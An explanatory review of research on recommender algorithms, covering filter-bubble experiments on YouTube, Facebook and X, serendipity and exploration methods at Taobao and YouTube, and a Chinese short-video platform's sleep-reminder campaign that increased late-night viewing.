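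A 23-minute session is too short to show slow change. A shift of 0.01 in a person's score per session would be too small for any single study here to detect, but it would matter if it built up over a year of daily viewing. It might also fade by the next morning. The design also left out the feedback loop at the centre of Pariser's argument, because the recommendations did not depend on viewing history beyond the video just watched. Liu and colleagues add that they could have missed a small group of unusually susceptible people, and that opinions on less familiar issues may be easier to move.

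### Bots that stand in for viewers

Audits with simulated users can include a viewing history. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 automated browsers, or "sock puppets". Each watched 30 seconds of 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum and then recorded what YouTube recommended. To place a video on the spectrum, the team found the people who had shared it on Twitter and counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) they followed:

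slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

The score runs from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). The first video on the homepage was very left-wing 58% of the time for puppets with a very left-wing history, and very right-wing 65.5% of the time for puppets with a very right-wing history. About 16% of the first recommendations to very left-wing puppets still leaned right.

The puppets then followed the "up next" videos for twenty steps. The average slant of the like-minded videos barely changed, from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right. But the share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of the puppets were shown at least one such recommendation.

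A sock puppet has no preferences, so this kind of audit can measure what YouTube offers someone with a given history, but not whether that person would have chosen something more partisan without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's preferences in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. From the browsing records of 87,988 Americans they took 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many far-right ones. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos as the real viewer, which gave them identical histories on YouTube. One bot then watched the viewer's next 60 videos, while the other three always chose the first video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.

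On average, the bots that relied on YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real viewers had. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another test, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to a moderate viewer's history. The sidebar stopped reflecting the far-right videos after about 30 more, while the homepage still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

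These two audits seem to conflict because they make different comparisons. Haroon and colleagues compared puppets with different histories and found that a partisan history brings partisan recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared the recommendations with what a partisan viewer went on to watch, and found the recommendations milder. Haroon's data also suggest that YouTube offers partisans a milder mix than they already watch. The team fitted a line relating the slant of each puppet's history to that of its homepage. A slope of 1 would mean the homepage was as partisan as the history, and 0 would mean no relation. The slope was 0.58 for the first recommendation and 0.36 for the first eight.

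That does not rule out an effect of the recommender. The real viewers had been using YouTube with its recommendations on, perhaps for years, so what Hosseinmardi and colleagues call preference may partly result from earlier recommendations. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce viewing of what it called borderline content, and nobody outside the company can test the old version.

Audits also disagree about which side benefits. When Haroon and colleagues gave puppet accounts an even mix of left-wing and right-wing videos, YouTube's recommendations leaned heavily right. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, based on 360 bots, reports a left lean. The two YouTube teams classified political content differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. On TikTok, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*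 reports a Republican skew.

### Turning the algorithm off, and on

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run field experiments on consenting users. Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 people on each platform and randomly moved some of them to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, for three months. These users saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and they spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

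Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested the filter bubble more directly in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. Facebook cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for a random part of the sample. Those users saw more posts from the other side and less uncivil language. Again, the team found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

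Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that turning an algorithm off is a poor test of the effects it had while on. In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the team could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

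Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as on Facebook, but switching it on did. Among the roughly 1,200 people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. They were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalty and feelings about the other party did not change.

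To measure the algorithm's effect on the feeds, the team asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts under each setting.

| Share of posts in the feed | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
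| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

People who switched to the algorithmic feed also began to follow more conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts appear in the chronological feed too, so the algorithm's influence lasted after it was turned off. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched than in those of people who had never left the chronological setting. This would explain why turning an algorithm off seems to have no effect.

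X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. On that measure, Democrats' feeds became slightly more mixed, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a filter bubble, where each side sees more of its own views. The change in opinions came mostly from Republicans and independents. Among posts by activists, however, the algorithm favoured the user's own side in both groups. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, an earlier study, also found some favouring of like-minded accounts. For 51 far-left participants, the algorithm raised the visibility of far-left friends by about 22%.

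Gauthier and colleagues randomised the feed people used during the study but not the one they had chosen before it. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but these users may also have differed in ways the survey did not measure. The findings apply to X in 2023, under Elon Musk's ownership. An algorithm with a different owner and aims could shift users' views in the other direction or have no effect.

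All these trials changed the feeds of scattered individuals while everyone else's stayed the same. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) instead models a chronological feed for a whole online debate. In the model, the debate becomes less segregated, an effect that does not appear when researchers look at individuals. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how people respond, but the trials could not have measured such an effect.

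### Hostile posts

A political feed can also do harm without narrowing what people see, by choosing the angriest posts from either side. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, and the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. The users rated all the posts without knowing which list each came from.

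The posts chosen by the algorithm were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than the chronological ones, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Users rated the algorithm's political posts as less worth seeing than those in the chronological feed. The study measured reactions to single posts, and those reactions may fade quickly.

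A 2025 study by Piccardi and colleagues tested whether changing the amount of hostility in people's feeds would change how they felt about the opposing party. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes. For ten days, the extension moved such posts down some people's feeds and up others'. Users who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the opposing party, and users who saw more felt colder, in each case by about two points on a scale of 100. Milli and colleagues note that moving hostile posts down did not reduce liking and sharing.

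The two-point shift is small, but it happened without anyone leaving the platform or changing sides. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain argued that the result helps reconcile the earlier experiments, because adjusting the political mix of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The same expert warned against generalising from ten days of a heated campaign. In a larger, later trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a browser extension re-ranked participants' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds with one of five algorithms, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. Three of the ten prespecified outcomes changed significantly: polarisation, positive experiences on the platforms and active time spent on them.

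### A survey of Romanian voters

These experiments found little sign that feeds trap people in their own opinions, but *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* (Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu, 2026) concludes that feeds can reinforce ideological divisions. The researchers surveyed 451 Romanian Facebook users in March and April 2025, before an election. Respondents rated four sets of eight statements from 1 ("not true at all") to 5 ("completely true"). The sets covered awareness of the algorithm, the variety of sources people thought they saw, the sameness of the opinions in their feeds, and how repetitively they interacted with posts.

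A statistical model sorted the respondents into three groups. The group that most concerned the researchers was fairly young and knew a lot about the algorithm, yet reported strong confirmation bias and repetitive interaction. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues infer that understanding the algorithm does not protect people from it and that platform design plays a decisive role.

The paper's abstract describes this group as the largest, but its estimates imply that it is the smallest, at about 7% of the sample, or 33 people. Scores are standardised to average zero across the whole sample, so a group this far above average on every measure could make up half the sample only if the others scored far below average, and they did not. The group averaged about 38 on all four of the original scales, which run from 8 to 40. These may have been heavy users who were unusually aware of their feeds, but people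 who tend to agree with any questionnaire statement would produce much the same pattern.

People who reported more repetitive interaction also reported more like-minded feeds (a correlation of 0.47), but a survey of this kind cannot show that Facebook was the cause. The algorithm may have narrowed the feeds of people who clicked a lot, or committed partisans may have clicked more and followed more allies, which would be selective exposure. Everyone answered only once, so the data can't show which came first, and there was no comparison group with a different feed. The researchers also relied on people's descriptions of their feeds and did not see the feeds themselves. The respondents were not a cross-section of voters, since the team recruited through social media and personal contacts, and only 6.8% of those who opened the survey finished it.

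The survey can still show how people experience their feeds and which impressions tend to go together, which experiments often leave out. If the finding about awareness held up in a representative sample, it would be a reason to doubt that teaching people about algorithms is enough. Researchers would have to change an algorithm to learn whether a different one would help.

### Whether opposing views widen a person's outlook

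Showing people more opposing views, the usual remedy for political filter bubbles, may make some of them more partisan. In the best-known study to find this, Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Democrats and Republicans to follow a Twitter bot for a month that reposted messages from the other side's politicians, commentators, media and campaign groups. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but that change was small enough to be due to chance. If opposing views provoke people into defending their own, filter bubbles might even reduce political conflict.

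Other experiments have not found this hardening. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues increased people's exposure to the other side for three months, and their views did not become more extreme. In the YouTube experiments, Liu and colleagues found few differences between people given balanced lists and people given slanted ones. Where the groups differed, those with slanted lists were further towards their own side, the opposite of what a backlash would produce. Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. People who saw news from the opposing side became less negative about the other party, but their political opinions did not change.

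The bot's choice of messages may account for some of the difference. Politicians and commentators often write to rally their own supporters, so a Republican who reads such messages from Democrats for a month sees attacks as well as arguments. A liberal newspaper might be easier to accept. This explanation fits what happened when Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts up and down in people's feeds, but it is still a conjecture because nobody has yet randomised the hostility and the political side of posts separately in one long trial.

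Evidence that seeing opposing views broadens people's opinions is just as thin. Liu and colleagues describe a later experiment by Haroon's team with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which prompts led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Levy's result suggests that people may come to dislike their opponents less while still disagreeing with them. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the goal is to reduce hostility or to get people to reconsider their opinions.

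Users might also choose to see less from the other side if they could. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty posts by how much the person said they wanted to see them. The new list contained less anger and hostility, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the team broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the list became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

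## Taobao and YouTube: unexpected items in commercial recommenders

Shops and video services have reason to widen what they recommend, because people tire of repetitive feeds and new products and videos need an audience. They usually mix in unexpected items and hope that some are welcome. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping app, people who called a recommendation a pleasant surprise were more satisfied with it, although relevance and good timing mattered more than surprise. On YouTube, Google has found that showing videos whose appeal is less certain can slightly raise both use of the service and the number of topics people watch. Whether either result counts as escaping a filter bubble depends partly on the meaning of "serendipity", which researchers define in quite different ways.

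### Scoring a surprise

The English writer Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in a 1754 letter for discoveries made "by accidents and sagacity". Recommender researchers usually break it into components that software can estimate, as Smets, Michiels and colleagues (2022) describe in *Serendipity in Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*. The most common are relevance (the item suits the person's interests), novelty (the person did not know it) and unexpectedness (the person did not see it coming). A favourite band's new album may be novel but hardly unexpected, while a song from someone's schooldays can be unexpected even though they already know it.

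A simple way to rank items on this basis is a weighted sum:

score = (1 − w) × relevance + w × unexpectedness

Both components run from 0 to 1, and w sets how much unexpectedness counts. Relevance can be the predicted chance that the person will like the item, and unexpectedness its distance from what the person consumed before. Suppose that Mara's video app has four clips to rank, with these invented values:

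| Clip | Relevance | Unexpectedness | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourdough loaf | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Street food in Palermo | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| How yeast evolved | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Forklift repair | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

Raising w from 0.2 to 0.6 reverses the order, so Mara gets forklift repair, which she almost certainly doesn't want, instead of more baking. The yeast clip is the best candidate for a pleasant surprise, but it comes first only if w is between about 0.38 and 0.56, and that range would be different for another list. In a sum, a very high value on one component can make up for a very low value on the other. Multiplying the two values puts the yeast clip first (0.36), and requiring at least 0.3 on each removes both the sourdough and the forklift.

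Much also depends on how a team measures unexpectedness. Some use distance from the person's history, others low popularity, and others distance from what a very basic recommender would suggest. A forklift clip with fifty million views is unexpected for Mara by the first measure but not by the second. Chen et al. (2019) compared such formulas with answers from more than 10,000 users of a Chinese shopping app. Formulas based on a person's own profile matched what users felt better than formulas based on popularity.

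### What people call serendipitous

Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *What Is Serendipity?*, started from people's experiences instead. In the second half of 2024 they interviewed 17 people in Belgium who often used services such as Spotify, Instagram and Netflix, and asked about interesting or valuable things they had discovered there. They concluded that serendipity is an unintended encounter with content that feels fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. All three qualities are necessary, but each can arise in several ways:

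- Content feels fortuitous if it was hard to find, unexpected, or met an interest the person was not aware of.
- It feels refreshing if it is new to the person, unlike their usual choices, or revives an old interest.
- It feels enriching if it is, for example, intriguing, useful or moving, and has no bad effect such as leaving the person demotivated.

One man used Spotify's song radio to find a new wave band from Belarus, and he and his friends now go to a festival in The Hague every year. Binst and colleagues call this taste-deepening serendipity, because the music was new to him but close to what he already liked. They use the term taste-broadening for another man's purchase of moccasin-style shoes on the fashion site Zalando, which he would never have looked for. A third person rediscovered Taylor Swift through a TikTok trend.

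The weighted sum would undervalue two of these three finds. The Belarusian band was close to the listener's history, so it would score low on unexpectedness, and the Taylor Swift song was not new. An item's score also leaves out the moment and setting in which a person comes across it. Smets and colleagues point out that library visitors are more likely to make a chance find when books face outwards than when only the spines show, although the books are the same.

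The interviews describe finds that people remember, so they can't show how often a service produces one, and they give a designer no way to rank items before anyone has seen them. Ten of the 17 participants were aged 20 to 30, and some knew the interviewer. Binst and colleagues derived the three qualities from the same interviews they use to support them. They did show the result to the last two participants, whose examples led to no changes.

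### The Taobao survey

Researchers can combine the two approaches by asking many people about one specific recommendation each. *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of this kind on Taobao. Between 21 December 2017 and 11 January 2018, each volunteer saw one recommended product and rated nine statements about it on a five-point scale, including "The item recommended to me is a pleasant surprise." Of the 3,039 people who joined, 2,348 remained after the team removed invalid answers and outliers.

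The team fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions based on their prior assumptions about which answers influence which others. A coefficient of 0.3 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the first answer scored 0.3 standard deviations higher on the second, with the other predictors held equal. Four answers predicted serendipity: timeliness (0.369), relevance (0.264), unexpectedness (0.234) and novelty (0.181). Serendipity predicted satisfaction (0.305) and, more weakly, the intention to buy (0.161).

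Some influences pass through several arrows. Unexpectedness reaches satisfaction only through serendipity, so its total effect is 0.234 × 0.305, or about 0.07. Multiplying the published coefficients along each route and adding the routes together gives these totals:

| Answer | Effect on serendipity | Effect on satisfaction | Effect on intention to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
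| Relevance | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Novelty | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Unexpectedness | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Shoppers were most satisfied with recommendations that suited them and came at the right time. Unexpectedness helped make a recommendation a pleasant surprise but added little to satisfaction.

Chen and colleagues describe these links as causal, but the study's design can't establish that. Each person gave all nine answers in one sitting, and someone who simply likes a product may agree that it is timely, relevant and surprising. The model fits the answers well, but a model with some of the causal directions reversed might fit them too.

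The algorithm, by contrast, was chosen at random. Each shopper's product came from one of four: the most-clicked products, a version of collaborative filtering tuned for relevance, a version that recommended from unfamiliar categories, and a serendipity version. The serendipity version also crossed categories, but used the order in which people had clicked on products. It came first on serendipity, satisfaction, intention to buy, relevance and timeliness. The most-clicked products came first on unexpectedness and last on satisfaction.

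The serendipity algorithm does not seem to have widened what people saw. Shoppers judged its products to be more similar to Taobao's earlier recommendations than the relevance algorithm's were, and no more different from their past purchases. In 2018, Kotkov and colleagues surveyed 475 users of a film recommender and found nearly the reverse. Most of the eight kinds of serendipity they tested were associated with broader preferences, but none affected satisfaction.

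### Exploration on YouTube

Google measures people's behavior rather than their reported feelings. Its papers on exploration usually identify the service only as a video platform with billions of users, but many of the researchers work at YouTube, and *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) names YouTube. That paper is about balancing viewers' wish to explore against their wish for the familiar.

The simplest form of exploration reserves places in the feed. Mara's app had filled 97% of her feed with cooking by day eleven. If it had reserved 12 of her 60 daily places, four for each of her three subjects, and filled the other 48 as before, cooking would have grown at first but leveled off at two-thirds of the feed, because the reserved places would have kept producing evidence that she also likes travel and science. She would have finished about 40 clips a day instead of 44. A company that looks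 only at this month's viewing would see a loss of about a tenth, so it needs evidence that exploration has later benefits.

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), Su, Wang and colleagues looked for that evidence by reserving places for fresh videos and for "tail" videos that had received few positive reactions. An ordinary randomised test can't measure the effect on the catalogue, because once the test group discovers a good new video, the system can recommend it to the comparison group too. The team therefore divided the videos as well as the users, for example by letting 5% of users explore 5% of the videos. Letting those users explore the whole catalogue would have spread their views too thinly to change it.

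They then counted the videos that later found an audience without help. With reserved places, 119% more videos passed 100 positive reactions within a week. Over three months, about 50% more passed each threshold from 10,000 to 10 million.

To test whether viewers benefit from a larger catalogue, the team hid a random share of videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time and was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that found an audience. Su and colleagues infer that exploration makes people more satisfied in the long run by helping more videos find an audience. This assumes that adding videos has roughly the opposite effect of removing them, and they warn that the benefit may level off.

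These results measure the range of videos on the service, not the range that one person watches. The system chose fresh and tail videos by their similarity to what the person had already watched, so Mara would get new clips from little-known cooks.

A second method explores wherever the system is unsure. The system normally ranks videos by a predicted score. Su and colleagues replaced that score with a random draw from a bell curve around it:

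mean = φ · β, variance = σ² × φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

Here φ is a list of 128 numbers that describes this viewer paired with this video, β is a list of learned weights, Σ accumulates the pairings the system has already seen, and σ² is a constant. The variance shrinks as the system sees more similar pairings. For example, a familiar video might have a predicted score of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a new one 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Ranking by predicted score always puts the familiar video first, while the random draw puts the new one first about a quarter of the time.

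In a six-week test, this method increased the number of satisfied daily users and led to a 1.25% rise in the number of topics a person reacted to positively. Su and colleagues suggest that satisfaction rose either because people found new interests or because they simply like fresh short videos, but the test results can't show which.

### Language models that propose new interests

Both methods learn from the service's own records, which reflect what it has shown. A language model has knowledge from elsewhere, so it might connect interests that the service has never put together. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried this in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*. They sorted videos into 761 topics and trained Google's Gemini on 7,610 cases in which viewers had taken up a new topic. In one example, the viewer's recent topics are buses and tropical fruit,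 and the next is sharks and other sea life.

Running a language model for every visit would be too slow and costly, so the team had it propose a new topic in advance for each of the 579,121 ordered pairs of topics and stored the answers. When someone opens the app, the system picks two topics from that person's history and looks up the stored answer. An ordinary recommender then chooses videos within the proposed topic. In live tests, this method showed people more videos from topics they had never watched than any existing system did. More people watched at least 20 different topics in a week, and the same was true for higher thresholds up to 200. Watch time and the number of active users also rose.

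Adding people's reactions to the training was harder. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, first trained the model directly to propose topics that viewers would like. It soon began repeating popular words such as "cat", "BTS" (the Korean pop group) and "toys", and the share of answers in a usable format fell from over 99% to 2%. The team then used one model to propose five times as many topics as the service needs and a second, trained on viewers' combined reactions, to pick the best. People watched more of the recommended videos to the end, but the recommendations were slightly less novel.

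In *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also give the model frames from the videos. They count a recommendation as serendipitous if it shares a broad topic with the video just watched but has a different narrow topic. If the broad topic is baking, a wedding cake video recommended after a sourdough video counts, but an astronomy video does not. Their novelty measure is the share of a model's recommendations that no other model on the service made, so a video can count as novel even if the viewer has watched dozens like it.

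*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), presents the most recent system, which writes a short description of each viewer's interests and suggests related new ones. In a live test lasting over 30 days, watch time and the number of topics people engaged with each rose by 0.04%, and active users rose by 0.03%. If viewers engage with 25 topics each, that is one extra topic for every hundred viewers. The comparison group already had Google's full existing system, so the figures measure only what the new part added.

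Some of the measures in these tests matter mainly to the business, and others show whether people or the catalogue gained variety.

| Test | Use and satisfaction | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved places (2023) | Not the main outcome | About 50% more videos found a large audience |
| Random draws (2023) | More satisfied daily users | 1.25% more topics per person |
| Proposed topics (2024) | More watch time and active users | More people watched 20 to 200 topics a week |
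| Proposals ranked by reactions (2025) | More videos played through | Slightly fewer new topics shown than with unranked proposals |
| Video frames (2025) | More people watched over ten minutes a day | More recommendations that no other model made |
| Written interests (2026) | 0.04% more watch time | 0.04% more topics |

### What exploration costs

Exploration usually lowers accuracy in offline tests, but these can exaggerate the loss because they count a film as a miss if the person never rated it, even if they would have loved it. Bianchi (2025), in *Exploration on Demand*, built a film recommender that lets users choose how much of a list comes from groups of films they seldom watch. With exploration on, the average similarity between films in a ten-item list fell from 0.34 to 0.26. The system scored about 0 on NDCG, against 0.34 for collaborative filtering. NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and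 is higher when films that the person went on to rate highly are near the top of the list. The system also scored about 0 with exploration off, so exploration was not the main cause of the low score. The main cause was probably that the system picks films at random within each group.

On live services, recommending unexpected items usually lowers engagement, at least at first. Su and colleagues say that ordinary tests of exploration often find no change in engagement or a fall. *PIE* (2023) describes a four-week test on Facebook Watch in which exploration created more strong connections between viewers and creators but did not significantly change how much people watched or whether they came back.

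Some unfamiliar items are irrelevant. When two interests were hard to connect, the language model in the 2025 reaction-ranking system sometimes proposed topics with no logical link to either. Each irrelevant suggestion wastes a place in the feed, and people differ in how many they will tolerate.

In the Taobao survey, the serendipity algorithm produced significantly more satisfaction than the relevance and novelty algorithms among the more curious half of shoppers, but not among the less curious half. Wang, Chen and Yang surveyed over 10,000 users and also found that curiosity and personality affect which items feel serendipitous (*The Impacts of Item Features and User Characteristics on Users' Perceived Serendipity*, 2020).

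Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) argue in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* that a user's experience also matters. Using film and music records, they looked for the point at which more varied recommendations stop making the system better at predicting what each user chooses next. Users with short histories reached this saturation point sooner. The researchers conclude that pushing novelty equally on everyone disadvantages newer or less active users.

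That is plausible, but the method alone could produce the same pattern. It marks a person as saturated as soon as extra variety brings no improvement. Someone with few recorded choices will often have no correct predictions at either of the first two levels, so the method marks them as saturated immediately. The records also come from people who never saw these recommendations. Google's 2026 test suggests the opposite, since most of the gain in satisfied watch time came from casual users, although they received suggestions based on their existing interests as well as new ones.

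### Is it a way out of a filter bubble?

Recommendations can become more serendipitous without widening the range of what people see or choose. The listener who found the Belarusian band loved the discovery and became more devoted to new wave. Taobao's best algorithm pleased people with products that resembled its earlier suggestions, and the 2025 video system by definition keeps its surprises within one broad topic. All three address boredom, but countering a filter bubble requires a change in that range.

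The better evidence is the number of topics per person, which rose in several Google tests. This change in behaviour weakens the claim that a commercial recommender must narrow what people watch to keep them watching. But the published increases are about 1% or less, and an average can rise when people who already watch widely add a few more topics and people with a single interest add none.

A filter bubble also develops over time, and none of these tests tracked how a person's range would have changed over years without exploration. If it was shrinking by 5% a year, a one-off gain of 1.25% would only delay the narrowing. If it was stable, the same gain would be a small improvement to a feed that was not a bubble. The tests also don't show whether people's tastes changed, which requires asking them, as researchers have done in small studies of unfamiliar news and music.

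Videos suggested for new interests also have to pass the recommender's final ranking. In Google's 2026 test, they got 41% fewer showings than videos suggested for existing interests because both went through the same ranking. Viewers who did see them were 13.6% more likely to watch. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking undervalues unfamiliar videos. It may also mean that the ranking let through only the most promising ones, in which case showing more would lower the rate. Google could test this by adding a random sample of the rejected videos to the feed.

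## A sleep-reminder campaign that changed a short-video feed

In spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform tried to reduce late-night use by showing people clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75%, and some of the increase remained eight weeks after the campaign ended. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, argue that the clips worked as accidental exploration, because people's reactions revealed tastes that the recommender had missed. That would make the campaign a natural test of whether one unexpected item can widen a feed. There is fairly good evidence that the recommender learned something, but the feeds hardly became more varied.

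### How the campaign worked

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. Its feed offers a typical user about 400 videos a day, and the user watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. For the campaign, 28 actors, singers, comedians and other celebrities recorded friendly sleep reminders, generally under thirty seconds long.

The system normally scores each video from the user's tastes, the video's features and the context, such as the time of day. From 29 April to 6 May, for a random 10% of users, it added a constant to the score of every reminder between 1 and 5 a.m.:

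score = f(user, video, context) + b

The extra b made a reminder more likely to reach the feed but did not guarantee it. Once a reminder appeared, the system removed b for that user, so the campaign boosted at most one clip per person. The platform did not tell the researchers how large b was.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the boosted group with 100,000 others. A reminder reached 18.48% of the boosted group and 2.26% of the others. Late-night use rose by an average of 14.75% across the whole boosted group, most of whom never got a reminder. Total use rose by 2.18%, or a little over two minutes on a typical 1.8 hours a day. If all of that increase came from the extra 16% whom the boost reached, each of them spent about 14 more minutes a day in the app after a reminder that lasted less than half a minute.

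The gain in total use shrank to 1% or less in the following weeks and was no longer detectable after the sixth, but the gain in late-night use was still 3.6% in the eighth week. Luo and colleagues also estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among the people the boost reached. This overstates the change in those people's habits, because their extra time is measured against the average for everyone, including the third of the sample who never opened the app at night during the campaign.

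The reminders may have worked as intended for people who had not used the app at night in the week before. Among them, the boosted group spent about 2% less time on it at night than the others, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why a reminder to sleep could keep people up

The feedback loop that filled Mara's feed with cooking can also keep a subject out. If the system underestimates how much someone likes celebrity clips, it shows few of them, so the person rarely gets the chance to watch one and the log contains little evidence of the mistake.

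Luo and colleagues add that platforms do not revise their recommendations after every small signal, because updates cost money and effort. They call the range of evidence too weak to trigger a change the "inaction zone". In their model, new evidence moves the system's estimate of a taste part of the way to the truth:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × true taste

Here w is the weight of the new evidence, and it grows as the evidence becomes more informative. The feed changes only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold.

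Suppose Mara would ideally like celebrity clips to make up 30% of her feed, but the system estimates 10% and shows her that share. The feed changes only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold of 5 percentage points. A week of ordinary browsing includes few celebrity clips, so w is only 0.1, the estimate rises to 12%, and the feed stays the same. Then a boosted reminder from an actor she likes holds her attention, and w rises to 0.5. The new estimate is 20%, which is past the threshold, so the next update doubles the share of celebrity clips. They stay in her feed after the boost ends because the system now recommends them based on its own estimate.

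The model assumes that people watch more when the feed is closer to their tastes. Fit is one minus the squared gap between taste and feed, and for Mara it rises from 0.96 to 0.99.

This explains how the effect could outlast the campaign better than it explains the campaign week. In the model, use rises at first because the boosted clips improve the feed directly. But one clip of under thirty seconds cannot fill 14 minutes a day, so the system must have relearned within days or the reminder must have had some other effect. Luo and colleagues say that the platform updates its models in batches, but not how often.

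### Tests against other explanations

Luo and colleagues could not see inside the recommender, so they inferred the update from its effects. The mix of subjects in the feed changed and stayed changed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group and the share of anime was 2.5% higher, while books fell by 2.4% and cars by 1.8%. These are relative changes, so games went from 3.92% of recommendations to 4.07%. If the celebrities had merely persuaded people to stay, or the clips had been a novelty, use should have fallen back soon after the campaign, and other kinds of video should have been unaffected.

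A harder rival to exclude is advertising. The reminders might have made people keener on celebrities and related entertainment, with the recommender simply following them. To separate the two, the researchers split viewing into parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people play

The first part reflects the system's choices, and the second reflects people's responses. Recommendations increased most in categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in users' feeds before the experiment. But the share of recommended videos that people played rose in nearly every category, whether or not it was related to celebrities. If advertising had caused this, the share should have risen most in the related categories. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had also become better at choosing videos within each category.

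Other results fit this explanation less well. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than the share of games, although celebrity entertainment was the taste the system had supposedly discovered. The researchers also expected the largest effect among people whose feeds had contained a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system's predictions would be least certain for them. The estimated effect is largest in that group, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance.

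The tests also don't rule out a change of habit. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would have repeated people's old viewing patterns, not altered the mix. But the system takes the time of day into account, so people who had got used to staying up might have received more games and anime simply because it recommends those at 2 a.m. Comparing feeds at the same hour would help settle this.

The comparison group may have changed a little too, because the recommender learns from all its users together. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. The experiment covered one kind of message on one platform, and it didn't measure sleep or whether people welcomed the extra viewing.

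### More varied or only better fitted

The paper reports how often each category appeared but does not measure diversity. By a rough calculation from its figures, the gains across all 38 categories in the eight weeks after the campaign add up to about 0.4% of recommendations, or fewer than two videos out of 400 a day. If the whole shift fell on the people the boost reached, it would be about ten videos a day for each of them.

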